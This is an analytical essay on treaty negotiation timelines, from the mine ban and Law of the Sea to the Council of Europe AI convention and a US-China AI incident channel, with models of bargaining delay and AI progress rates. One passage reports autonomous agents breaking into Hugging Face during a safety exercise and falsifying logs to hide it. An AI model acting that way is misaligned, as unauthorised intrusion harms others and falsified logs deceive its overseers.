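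A separate treaty might influence states that do not join it by making the weapons less acceptable, as the mine ban appears to have done. This would probably work less well for autonomous weapons. Campaigners could show photographs of mines and the people they injured, but it is hard to prove that a machine chose a particular victim. Many governments had also come to doubt the military value of mines, whereas the value of autonomy seems to be growing. States that feel threatened may be especially reluctant to give it up. Of the five countries that gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban, only Finland joined that September's statement in favour of negotiating on autonomous weapons.

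Much of the effect of a separate treaty would depend on producers that are neither firmly for nor firmly against one. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November, while NPR counted them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. If both joined, the treaty would cover two large European arms industries and put some pressure on their allies. Without them, its members would mainly be countries that make few autonomous weapons.

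The compromise gives undecided governments a reason to wait until 2028, because the experts might still recommend a protocol. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW, and some observers and former military officers now say that states should be ready to consider another forum. Canada took the landmine talks outside the CCW in 1996, even though the parties had just tightened their rules on mines. But Canada had a text that banned the weapon outright and offered a date for signing it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would first have to agree on which weapons to ban and which only to regulate.

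## The Council of Europe convention and other AI diplomacy

While the talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva, other governments wrote a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in less than two years. They negotiated it in the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Any country can join the convention, but it had still not entered into force by the autumn of 2026.

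### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asked a new committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The fullest account of what followed is Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews. The new committee recommended a binding convention in December 2020. A public consultation the next spring drew 260 responses and showed broad support, though some companies and technical experts feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or quickly become outdated. In December 2021 the committee published a list of possible elements, which became the basis of the treaty.

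| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | September 2019–June 2022 | 2 years 9 months |
| Negotiation | June 2022–May 2024 | 23 months |
| Ratification | Since May 2024 | More than 2 years, unfinished |

The serious bargaining took only about a year, from spring 2023 until delegates finished the text in March 2024. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 because the EU had not finished its own AI law, the AI Act. EU governments gave the Commission its negotiating instructions in November 2022. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

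### Why the negotiators could finish quickly

The Council of Europe already had a secretariat, legal experts and procedures for making treaties, so governments did not have to argue about where to negotiate. It had also produced a cybercrime convention that now has 76 parties, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an introduction by Rotenberg (2025), a member of both AI committees.

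It also helped that the organisation had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine and that neither China nor India took part. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks as observers. They had no vote, but the United States had great influence because the Europeans wanted it to sign. The talks therefore resembled a negotiation among like-minded states, except that the United States had serious reservations about the treaty's scope.

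The treaty also requires little new. An explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) says the treaty creates no new human rights and only applies existing obligations to AI. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect privacy, equality, transparency and similar principles, so a country can comply by keeping laws it already has, or even by using guidance that is not legally binding. The more specific duties include assessing risks and giving people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights.

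The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which had revised it in November 2023. EU members could comply with the convention by complying with the AI Act, so a looser text would not change their rules at home. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several others preferred wide participation to an ambitious treaty that few countries outside Europe would join.

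Governments also kept everyone else out of the drafting group. The 68 observers from civil society and industry could attend the larger meetings and comment on drafts, but they often had little time to comment. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* attributes their exclusion to a request from Washington. Officials told Hoxtell that excluding them made the talks faster and more candid, since negotiating positions had been leaking. It is hard to tell how much time this saved. The landmine negotiations finished faster with campaigners in the room, although those campaigners and most of the governments wanted the same thing.

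### The exemptions for companies and national security

The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI, including use by companies acting on a government's behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration had limited authority over companies without one. American negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries that opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them in every country that did not opt out.

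Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the law firm Akin Gump, adds Israel to the list and reports that all five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. It describes a stalemate at the meeting of 23–26 January 2024, less than two months before the deadline for finishing the text.

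The compromise was closer to the American position. Every party must address the risks from companies' AI systems, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says can be voluntary. But the Commission secured a requirement that each government declare its choice. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act.

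The two sides swapped positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because any country could apply to join, and American officials did not want a government such as China's to become a party without accepting limits on how its security services used AI. But EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no authority to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way. Under the treaty, security work is expected only to respect existing international law and democratic institutions. The two sides did not have to negotiate over armed forces, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence.

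Governments also broadly agreed to exempt research and development. Civil society groups wanted binding duties from the design stage, but officials feared these would hold back innovation. The treaty therefore does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The EU and the United States each removed the subject it could not accept, and the other side accepted a weaker treaty. This was quicker than trading concessions, but the treaty left out much of what it was supposed to cover. The EU's data protection supervisor called the draft a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted the treaty's unequal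 coverage of public and private bodies.

### Whether the treaty covers the most capable systems

The treaty's definition of an AI system covers the most capable models, but the treaty has no rules specifically for them. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities or on the computing power a company may use to train it. The explanatory report says the treaty is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such.

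The exemptions matter most for these systems. Private companies build nearly all of them, so a government can meet its obligations through voluntary measures. Some of the main dangers arise during training and testing, before release, when the research exemption usually applies. The treaty does not cover military and intelligence uses at all.

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The convention did not apply because the United States had not ratified it. If it had, lawyers could have argued that the exercise fell outside the research exemption because it affected other people's rights. But the American government could have answered that OpenAI's own safety policies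 were an appropriate measure.

Two clauses could be stronger in practice. Article 16 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to provide for testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use, and to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A determined government could use these clauses to justify strict rules at home. However, each government decides whether a use is unacceptable, and the clause on bans concerns uses of AI, not the development of more capable models.

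Companies in the EU face binding rules under the AI Act, which would apply without the convention. The convention may make more difference in countries that have no AI law and want a model for one. It is therefore better evidence that governments can agree quickly on general principles than that they can agree quickly to restrict advanced AI.

The treaty's defenders could reply that a framework convention is only a beginning. Its preamble says further instruments may follow, and its parties are to consider additions when they meet. Governments strengthened the ozone agreements in this way, but they had set a target date for the first protocol when they adopted the framework. The AI convention has no such date, and its parties cannot meet until it enters into force.

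### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

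The EU signed and ratified on behalf of its 27 members, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The three ratifications from members will therefore probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five countries outside Europe have also signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump, although his predecessor's negotiators did much to shape the text.

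The mine ban had its forty ratifications in less than ten months, while the AI convention did not have five after two years. One possible reason is that governments and a large public campaign wanted what the mine ban required, whereas ratifying the AI convention gives a country little immediate protection. The AI convention's flexible wording made it easier to finish but may also have made ratification seem less urgent.

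### Discussion at the United Nations

Javadi, writing in 2024, expected a binding treaty to be much harder to reach at the United Nations. The Council of Europe brought together mostly like-minded countries, and even they reached agreement only by leaving out national security and letting governments decide how to deal with companies. At the UN, China, Russia and many developing countries would also have to agree, or the majority would have to go ahead without them. He thought the most plausible outcome was a strong treaty that the leading AI powers refused to join, just as the nuclear powers refused to join the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons.

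His comparison is less useful for a narrower agreement. Countries with different political systems would find it especially hard to agree on democracy and the rule of law, the main subjects of the European treaty. They might find it easier to agree to report dangerous accidents, because that would not require shared political values.

The UN has not started to negotiate either kind of treaty. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly then created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel is to summarise research without recommending particular policies, which governments can discuss in the dialogue. Neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. If governments later decided that they wanted binding rules, both could help prepare for negotiations,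 as scientific workshops did before the Montreal Protocol.

The United States has opposed giving the UN a larger role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The General Assembly could still give a mandate to negotiate a treaty by majority vote, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, would probably not join.

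### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

Washington has been more willing to talk directly to China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate versions of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

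In both versions, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", so it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

The incident channel is a more practical commitment, but neither version presents it as part of a binding agreement. The White House gave no start date, and the two governments did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

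Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested several things it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

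These differences could determine whether the channel is useful. A low threshold would give early warning but might force companies to reveal secrets to a rival country, while a high one might leave the channel unused until after a disaster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. But he thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

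The closest precedent is the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which governments could negotiate quickly because experts had already settled what countries should report. Triolo thought the United States and China would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Each government could begin the first step without waiting for the other or for a treaty.

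## What makes negotiations long or short

Governments took from 18 weeks to more than eleven years to negotiate the treaties in the table. Preparation ends and negotiation begins with the mandate, or with the opening of formal talks where the mandate is hard to date, as with blinding lasers and the test ban.

| Agreement | Preparation | Negotiation | Ratification | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
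| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955–Oct 1958: 3 years 5 months | Oct 1958–July 1963: 4 years 9 months | July–Oct 1963: 11 weeks | France, China |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Nov 1967–Dec 1970: 3 years | Dec 1970–Apr 1982: 11 years 4 months | Apr 1982–Nov 1994: 12½ years | United States |
| CCW and its first mine protocol | 1957–1977: 20 years | 1977–Oct 1980: just under 3 years | Oct 1980–Dec 1983: 3 years 2 months | Many mine-affected states, as of 1995 |
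| Early notification convention | Feb 1982–May 1986: 4 years 3 months | May–Sept 1986: 18 weeks | Sept–Oct 1986: 1 month | Small (136 parties) |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983–Mar 1985: 2 years | Mar 1985–Sept 1987: 2½ years | Sept 1987–Jan 1989: 15½ months | China and India, until after 1990 |
| Blinding laser protocol | 1986–Jan 1995: 8 years | Jan–Oct 1995: 9 months | Oct 1995–July 1998: 2 years 9 months | 17 of the CCW's 128 parties |
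| Mine ban | 1957–Oct 1996: 39 years | Oct 1996–Sept 1997: 11 months | Sept 1997–Mar 1999: 17 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions ban | Oct 2006–Feb 2007: 4 months | Feb 2007–May 2008: 15 months | May 2008–Aug 2010: 26 months | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine |
| High Seas Treaty | About 2006–Dec 2017: 11 years | Dec 2017–June 2023: 5½ years | June 2023–Jan 2026: 2 years 7 months | Too early to judge (at least 85 parties) |
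| Council of Europe AI convention | Sept 2019–June 2022: 2 years 9 months | June 2022–May 2024: 23 months | Unfinished since May 2024 | All signatories except the EU |
| Autonomous weapons | Since Apr 2013: more than 13 years | No clear mandate | None | No treaty |

Ten of these efforts produced a text. Five of the ten negotiations took less than two years, and only three took more than three. Preparation took longer than negotiation in six of them. (The table leaves out revisions of existing treaties, such as the amended mine protocol, which took 27 months, and the 1994 seabed agreement, which took about four years.)

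The preparation times depend heavily on what counts as a first proposal, so the next table gives the total time to entry into force for five treaties, counted from the earliest and latest starting dates that seem reasonable.

| Agreement | Early start | Total | Late start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | ICRC draft rules, 1957 | 42 years | Canada's invitation, Oct 1996 | 2 years 5 months |
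| Cluster munitions ban | Proposals on fragmentation weapons, 1972 | 38 years | Oslo meeting, Feb 2007 | 3½ years |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Pardo's speech, Nov 1967 | 27 years | Conference opens, Dec 1973 | 21 years |
| Montreal Protocol | UNEP research meeting, 1977 | 12 years | Formal talks, Dec 1986 | 2 years 1 month |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Soviet disarmament plan, May 1955 | 8 years 5 months | Kennedy's announcement, June 1963 | 4 months |

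The mine ban is the slowest of the five treaties by one count but took less than three years by the other. The Law of the Sea Convention took more than two decades by both counts, so it is the better example of a treaty that was slow to negotiate and ratify.

### What larger samples show

Eleven cases are too few to show how much any one factor matters. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in larger samples, often of trade agreements, because governments have made so many. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced negotiations and when they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

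They analysed these gaps with a Cox hazard model. The hazard is the chance that talks will end in the next short period, given that they have not ended yet. The model estimates how features of a negotiation raise or lower this chance:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after the talks have lasted for time t. Each x is a feature, such as the number of countries, and each β measures that feature's effect. A negative β lowers the chance of finishing, so the talks tend to last longer. The baseline can rise or fall over time in any way, but the model assumes that each feature multiplies it by the same factor throughout.

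For the natural logarithm of the number of partners, Moser and Rose estimate a β of −0.642. Going from two partners to four raises the logarithm by 0.693, which multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.642 × 0.693), or about 0.64. Suppose that two neighbouring countries have a 5 per cent chance of finishing in any month. Four countries would then have a chance of about 3.2 per cent. If the four came from different regions, for which β is −0.687, their chance would halve again to 1.6 per cent. If these monthly chances stayed constant, the average wait would rise from 20 months to 31 and then to 62. (The 5 per cent is invented for the example, since the model does not estimate the baseline.)

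Richer countries and those more open to trade also finished talks sooner. Covering services as well as goods made no clear difference to how long talks took, which is some evidence against the idea that every added subject slows them down.

Moser and Rose are pessimistic about global trade talks because of the number of countries involved. They note that the first round under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 participants and took 91 months. But the number of participants does not explain all of the increase. The Torquay round of 1950–51 had 38 participants and took seven months, while the Dillon round, ten years later, had 26 and took 22 months. The agenda also grew over the decades, so some of the later delay probably came from harder subjects.

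Data on other kinds of treaty are scarcer. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements that records how long the negotiations lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used 168 agreements to test several explanations for how long negotiations last. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations took longer, but those on other subjects were shorter. The early notification convention, which began at the IAEA, fits the second finding. The security negotiations may have taken longer because organisations are more likely to propose subjects that governments have avoided as too divisive, not because organisations slow down the talks.

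*The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, by Häge, uses a computer simulation of bargaining among EU governments to change one factor at a time, which real negotiations rarely allow. Each simulated negotiator starts at a preferred point on a two-dimensional map of possible policies and wants to belong to a group large enough to block a decision. With 27 governments, 20 can adopt a decision and eight can block one. In each round, negotiators may join the nearest group that is at least as large as their own. They are more likely to move if they are impatient and the other group's position is close, or if the others are close to outvoting them.

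Häge ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of settings, with six to 30 negotiators. The talks took longer when there were more negotiators or when the negotiators were more patient. Wider differences of opinion had only a small effect, and a split into two opposing camps had none. This last result depends on the assumption that once everyone belongs to a blocking group, the groups compromise without delay. In the seabed talks, the two main camps formed early and then spent years looking for a compromise. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how coalitions form than about how long opposing coalitions take to agree.

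The speed of ratification depends on different factors than the length of negotiations. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) studied how quickly states joined disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed stronger obligations or when they had a rivalry with another state. They joined faster when the treaty's terms were precise and when it delegated more authority, for example to a body that interprets or enforces the rules. There was only weak evidence that alliance members joined faster.

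Rivalry may help explain why Finland and Poland, which both border Russia, took so long to join the mine ban. The imprecise terms of the Council of Europe's AI convention may help explain why states have been slow to ratify it, although it is not a disarmament treaty.

*Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, gives a median of 3.6 years from agreement to entry into force for 29 intellectual property treaties and 1.9 years for 21 others. The mine ban, at 17 months, was only slightly faster than usual, while the Law of the Sea Convention was extremely slow.

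### The negotiations missing from the data

Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed, which makes trade talks look faster than they are. Suppose ten negotiations begin, and five finish after two years while the other five are still going after ten years. The finished talks took two years on average, but all ten have lasted an average of six years so far, and that average will rise as the unfinished talks continue. A hazard model can include unfinished talks by recording that they had not ended by a certain date, but only if researchers have identified those talks.

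*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) covers every trade negotiation that the United States or Canada began between 1980 and 2020, including those that failed. A negotiation counted if the governments had announced it publicly and met for at least one formal round. It counted as failed if they had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12. By this measure, 46 per cent failed. The failed talks lasted at least 1,942 months in total, or roughly five years each, about twice as long as the successful ones in Moser and Rose's sample. The two samples cover different countries, but the size of the difference suggests that leaving out failures makes negotiations look much shorter than they are.

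The failure rate also varies by type of agreement. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) found that a third of the two countries' investment treaty negotiations failed, compared with half of their trade negotiations.

Even Konken's data leave out proposals that never reached a first round, and she considers their total number unknowable. This makes preparation time especially hard to measure. Researchers can calculate that the High Seas Treaty took eleven years to get a mandate, but a proposal that has gone forty years without one may not appear in any dataset.

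People who argue about treaties also choose convenient examples. In 2010 some governments wanted a treaty on copyright exceptions for disabled readers, and the United States objected that treaties take a very long time. KEI replied with a list of successful negotiations, mostly on intellectual property, in which governments had generally agreed on the text in less than four years and often in less than two. The list omits failures and starts some counts late. For example, it puts the Patent Law Treaty of 2000 at one to two years, although a more ambitious version had been under discussion since 1983.

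People often cite the Law of the Sea Convention and the mine ban because they are famous, partly for how long the talks took. Choosing treaties this way makes diplomacy look slower than it is. Counting only successes has the opposite effect. The treaties in the first table are not a random sample either, so their median negotiating time of about two years is not a forecast for the next treaty.

### Why states may bargain longer over lasting agreements

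Governments should find it easier to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, agrees but points out that a long future also makes the terms more important. A government that expects to be bound by a treaty for fifty years has good reason to hold out another year for better terms.

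He models this as a war of attrition, in which two governments each prefer a different deal and wait for the other to give in. If neither gives in immediately, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The difference between the two deals is x − y, on a scale where the best possible deal is worth 1 a year. The two sides lose c₁ and c₂ each year without an agreement, and r is the annual rate at which governments discount the future. If x − y is 1, each side loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the average delay is one year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the average delay is two years. If the rate stays at 10 per cent but each side loses only 1 a year, the average delay is five years.

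The model allows only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that when governments can also propose compromises between the two, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether a longer future causes more delay. Some evidence does support his argument. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of agreements on various subjects and finds that bargaining took twice as long when the agreement had no fixed end date and was not otherwise short-term. However, governments may put end dates mainly on agreements that were already easier to reach.

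The seabed negotiations fit the argument well. Part XI was meant to be permanent, and governments expected it to divide large profits. Waiting did them little harm, because nobody was ready to mine. By the early 1990s they expected much smaller profits, so getting a good deal mattered less. The convention was also about to enter into force, so failing to agree would do more harm. They settled within about four years. All these changes should shorten the delay in Fearon's model.

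But other explanations fit the same facts. Fearon himself names the complexity of the Law of the Sea as a separate cause of delay, and the change of American government in 1981 had nothing to do with how long the convention would last. Part XI provided for a review after fifteen years of production, which should have made its original terms less important, but the amendment rules for that review became one of the main American objections.

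The mine ban is harder to reconcile with the argument, because governments negotiated it in eleven months even though it has no end date. In Fearon's model, each side needs the other's agreement. Delegates in Oslo could go ahead without the governments that wanted different terms, so those governments gained little by holding out.

Fearon also identifies a selection effect. Governments have no reason to bargain hard over a treaty they expect to be unenforceable, so they may agree quickly on something vague or not negotiate at all. A long negotiation can therefore be a sign that governments expect the rules to bind them, and a short one may only mean that little was at stake.

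### Great-power rivalry

Kravik (2021), a lawyer in Norway's foreign ministry, argues in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* that treaty-making has stalled mainly because the great powers can no longer agree on new binding rules. He finds that governments still regularly seek new treaties and that only some of the slowdown comes from having enough treaties already. He links this deadlock to the relative decline of the United States and its allies. He expects new global treaties with real regulatory effect to be rare until the rivalry between the great powers ends or becomes more cooperative.

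His examples cover several fields. The UN General Assembly's legal committee concluded its last treaty, on nuclear terrorism, in 2005. Governments adopted five treaties on outer space between 1967 and 1979, but since then they have relied mostly on voluntary guidelines. In 2015, after four years of consultations, governments could not agree on a new mechanism to improve compliance with the laws of war.

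Kravik treats the law of the sea as an exception for three reasons. Almost all governments accept its basic rules. Rights and duties are spread fairly evenly, so weaker states can use their combined influence even when a great power objects. And the negotiations have avoided forums where every decision requires consensus. The High Seas Treaty, adopted two years after his article, supports this part of his argument.

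The UN cybercrime convention is a stronger counterexample. Kravik notes that the General Assembly began that process in 2019 over American and European objections. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, when relations among the great powers were worse than they had been at the start. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a weaker counterexample, since Russia and China did not take part and it requires little of governments.

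The older cases also complicate his thesis. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and most of the space treaties date from the Cold War. Two rivals may find it easier to settle terms than several powers do today, which would fit Kravik's emphasis on shifting influence. But rivalry alone doesn't prevent agreement. It matters more when the rivals want different things from the treaty, as they do on autonomous weapons.

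### Comparing the treaties

The best evidence about major powers comes from negotiations in which one government changed its position while little else changed. The Soviet Union accepted a limited test ban on 2 July 1963, and negotiators had a text 23 days later. The United States dropped its opposition to a laser protocol on 1 September 1995, and governments adopted one six weeks later. The American reversal on seabed mining in 1981 had the opposite effect. Similarly, Konken's trade data show that changes of leadership during talks make failure more likely. These cases show that one government's consent can determine the timing of an agreement, but they don't explain why governments change their minds.

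Negotiations also go faster when states proceed without a reluctant power, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. But that power then remains outside the treaty, so negotiating time alone is a poor measure of success.

The effect of the decision rule is harder to separate from the effect of opposition. The Arms Trade Treaty shows that changing the rule can get a finished text adopted, but not how much time voting saves while governments are still drafting one. Häge cites several studies of EU law-making that found governments decide faster when a qualified majority is enough. Yet the laser protocol and the early notification convention both passed quickly by consensus. Requiring consensus probably adds little time when no government is determined to block the text. The Ottawa Process doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because its organisers changed several things at once.

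The effects of the number of states and the number of issues are also hard to separate. The Law of the Sea conference had about 160 states and 25 agenda items, so comparing it with a smaller, narrower negotiation cannot show which of the two made it longer. But the same delegates agreed on the 200-mile zone early and on seabed mining last. The number of states cannot explain that difference, so the subject must have mattered more. Small groups can also take a long time to agree, as the test ban talks showed. This does not contradict Moser and Rose, who estimate the effect of adding a country when other conditions are similar.

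Uncertainty about a technology could lengthen or shorten negotiations. Blinding lasers and seabed mining were both largely hypothetical when governments negotiated over them, but the laser talks took nine months and the seabed talks more than a decade. The talks also differed in how much money was at stake and whether the rules banned something or shared it out. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that governments are more likely to choose agreements of limited duration when uncertainty is greater. If such agreements are quicker to negotiate, uncertainty could sometimes shorten talks, although it can also give governments more to disagree about.

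Disasters seem to help most when a text already exists, as the guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents did before Chernobyl. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, reports that a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism had 42 signatories before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 131 three months later. Many of the new signatories then took a long time to ratify it, because diplomats in New York had felt more urgency than governments and parliaments at home.

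An existing draft is partly a sign that governments already agree, and that agreement, rather than the draft, may explain why the talks go faster. The high-seas talks are better evidence that a draft helps, because the same delegates worked faster once they had a full text. But a draft cannot resolve a real conflict of interests, as the 1958 conference on the law of the sea showed.

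## What the pace of treaties implies for governing advanced AI

Many people worry that governments cannot keep up with AI, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while two hobbits want him to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down.

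### The mismatch argument

Set out in steps, the argument that treaties would come too late runs as follows:

1. AI systems become much more capable within months.
2. Governments take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, often after years spent getting a mandate.
3. A treaty can prevent a danger only if it binds the leading states before the danger arrives, on terms that still suit the technology.
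4. A treaty on advanced AI would therefore come too late, or be out of date when it came.

There is good evidence for the first step. One common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a system can complete. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. In March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. About two years later METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which Anthropic says was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

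If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. The mine ban took fourteen months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony. With a doubling time of four months, task length would grow by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11, over that period. A system that could handle 16-hour tasks at the start would handle 180-hour tasks by the end, or about four and a half weeks of full-time work. The table applies the same calculation to other negotiations.

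| Negotiation | Length | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention | 18 weeks | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Mine ban, invitation to signing | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 23 months | 54 times | 10 times |
| Third Law of the Sea conference | 9 years | 134 million times | 44,000 times |

The last row is absurd, because 27 doublings from 16 hours would produce tasks that take one person about a million years. Nobody could write such a task or measure how long it takes a person. With a doubling time of seven months, the result would be about 350 years. Both doubling times come from recent data, yet after nine years their results differ by a factor of 3,000. The calculation is reasonable for a year or two, but we cannot use it to predict what AI will be like at the end of a negotiation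 as long as the Law of the Sea conference.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. METR's headline figures give the length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, and a system that can work eleven times longer is not necessarily eleven times more dangerous. The trend also depends on several inputs, and it could slow down or speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year, and improvements made after training added roughly another threefold gain. A shortage of money, chips or electricity could slow the growth in training computation. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to take over much of the research, which could produce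 a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Forecasts of AI milestones vary widely. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disputes this forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In February 2025 the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030.

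If governments agreed on a mandate in January 2027, negotiated for two years and then took seventeen months to bring the treaty into force, as with the mine ban, it would begin to bind them in June 2030. That is later than the earliest of these forecasts but earlier than the latest, so the treaty would not necessarily come too late. Its timing depends heavily on when governments agree on a mandate, and nobody has yet proposed a realistic date for that.

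The third step of the argument is weaker than the first two. A duty to report serious AI accidents would be useful whenever it began, and negotiations can change what governments do before a treaty binds them, as the talks on blinding lasers did. The third step is most convincing for an irreversible danger, such as losing control of a system that can resist correction, because a treaty that came even a month late might be worthless.

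### How far the precedents fit AI

Landmines and seabed nodules differ from AI in ways that affect how long a treaty would take. AI is more often compared to nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be useful when the technologies differ, because it can show which methods would fail.

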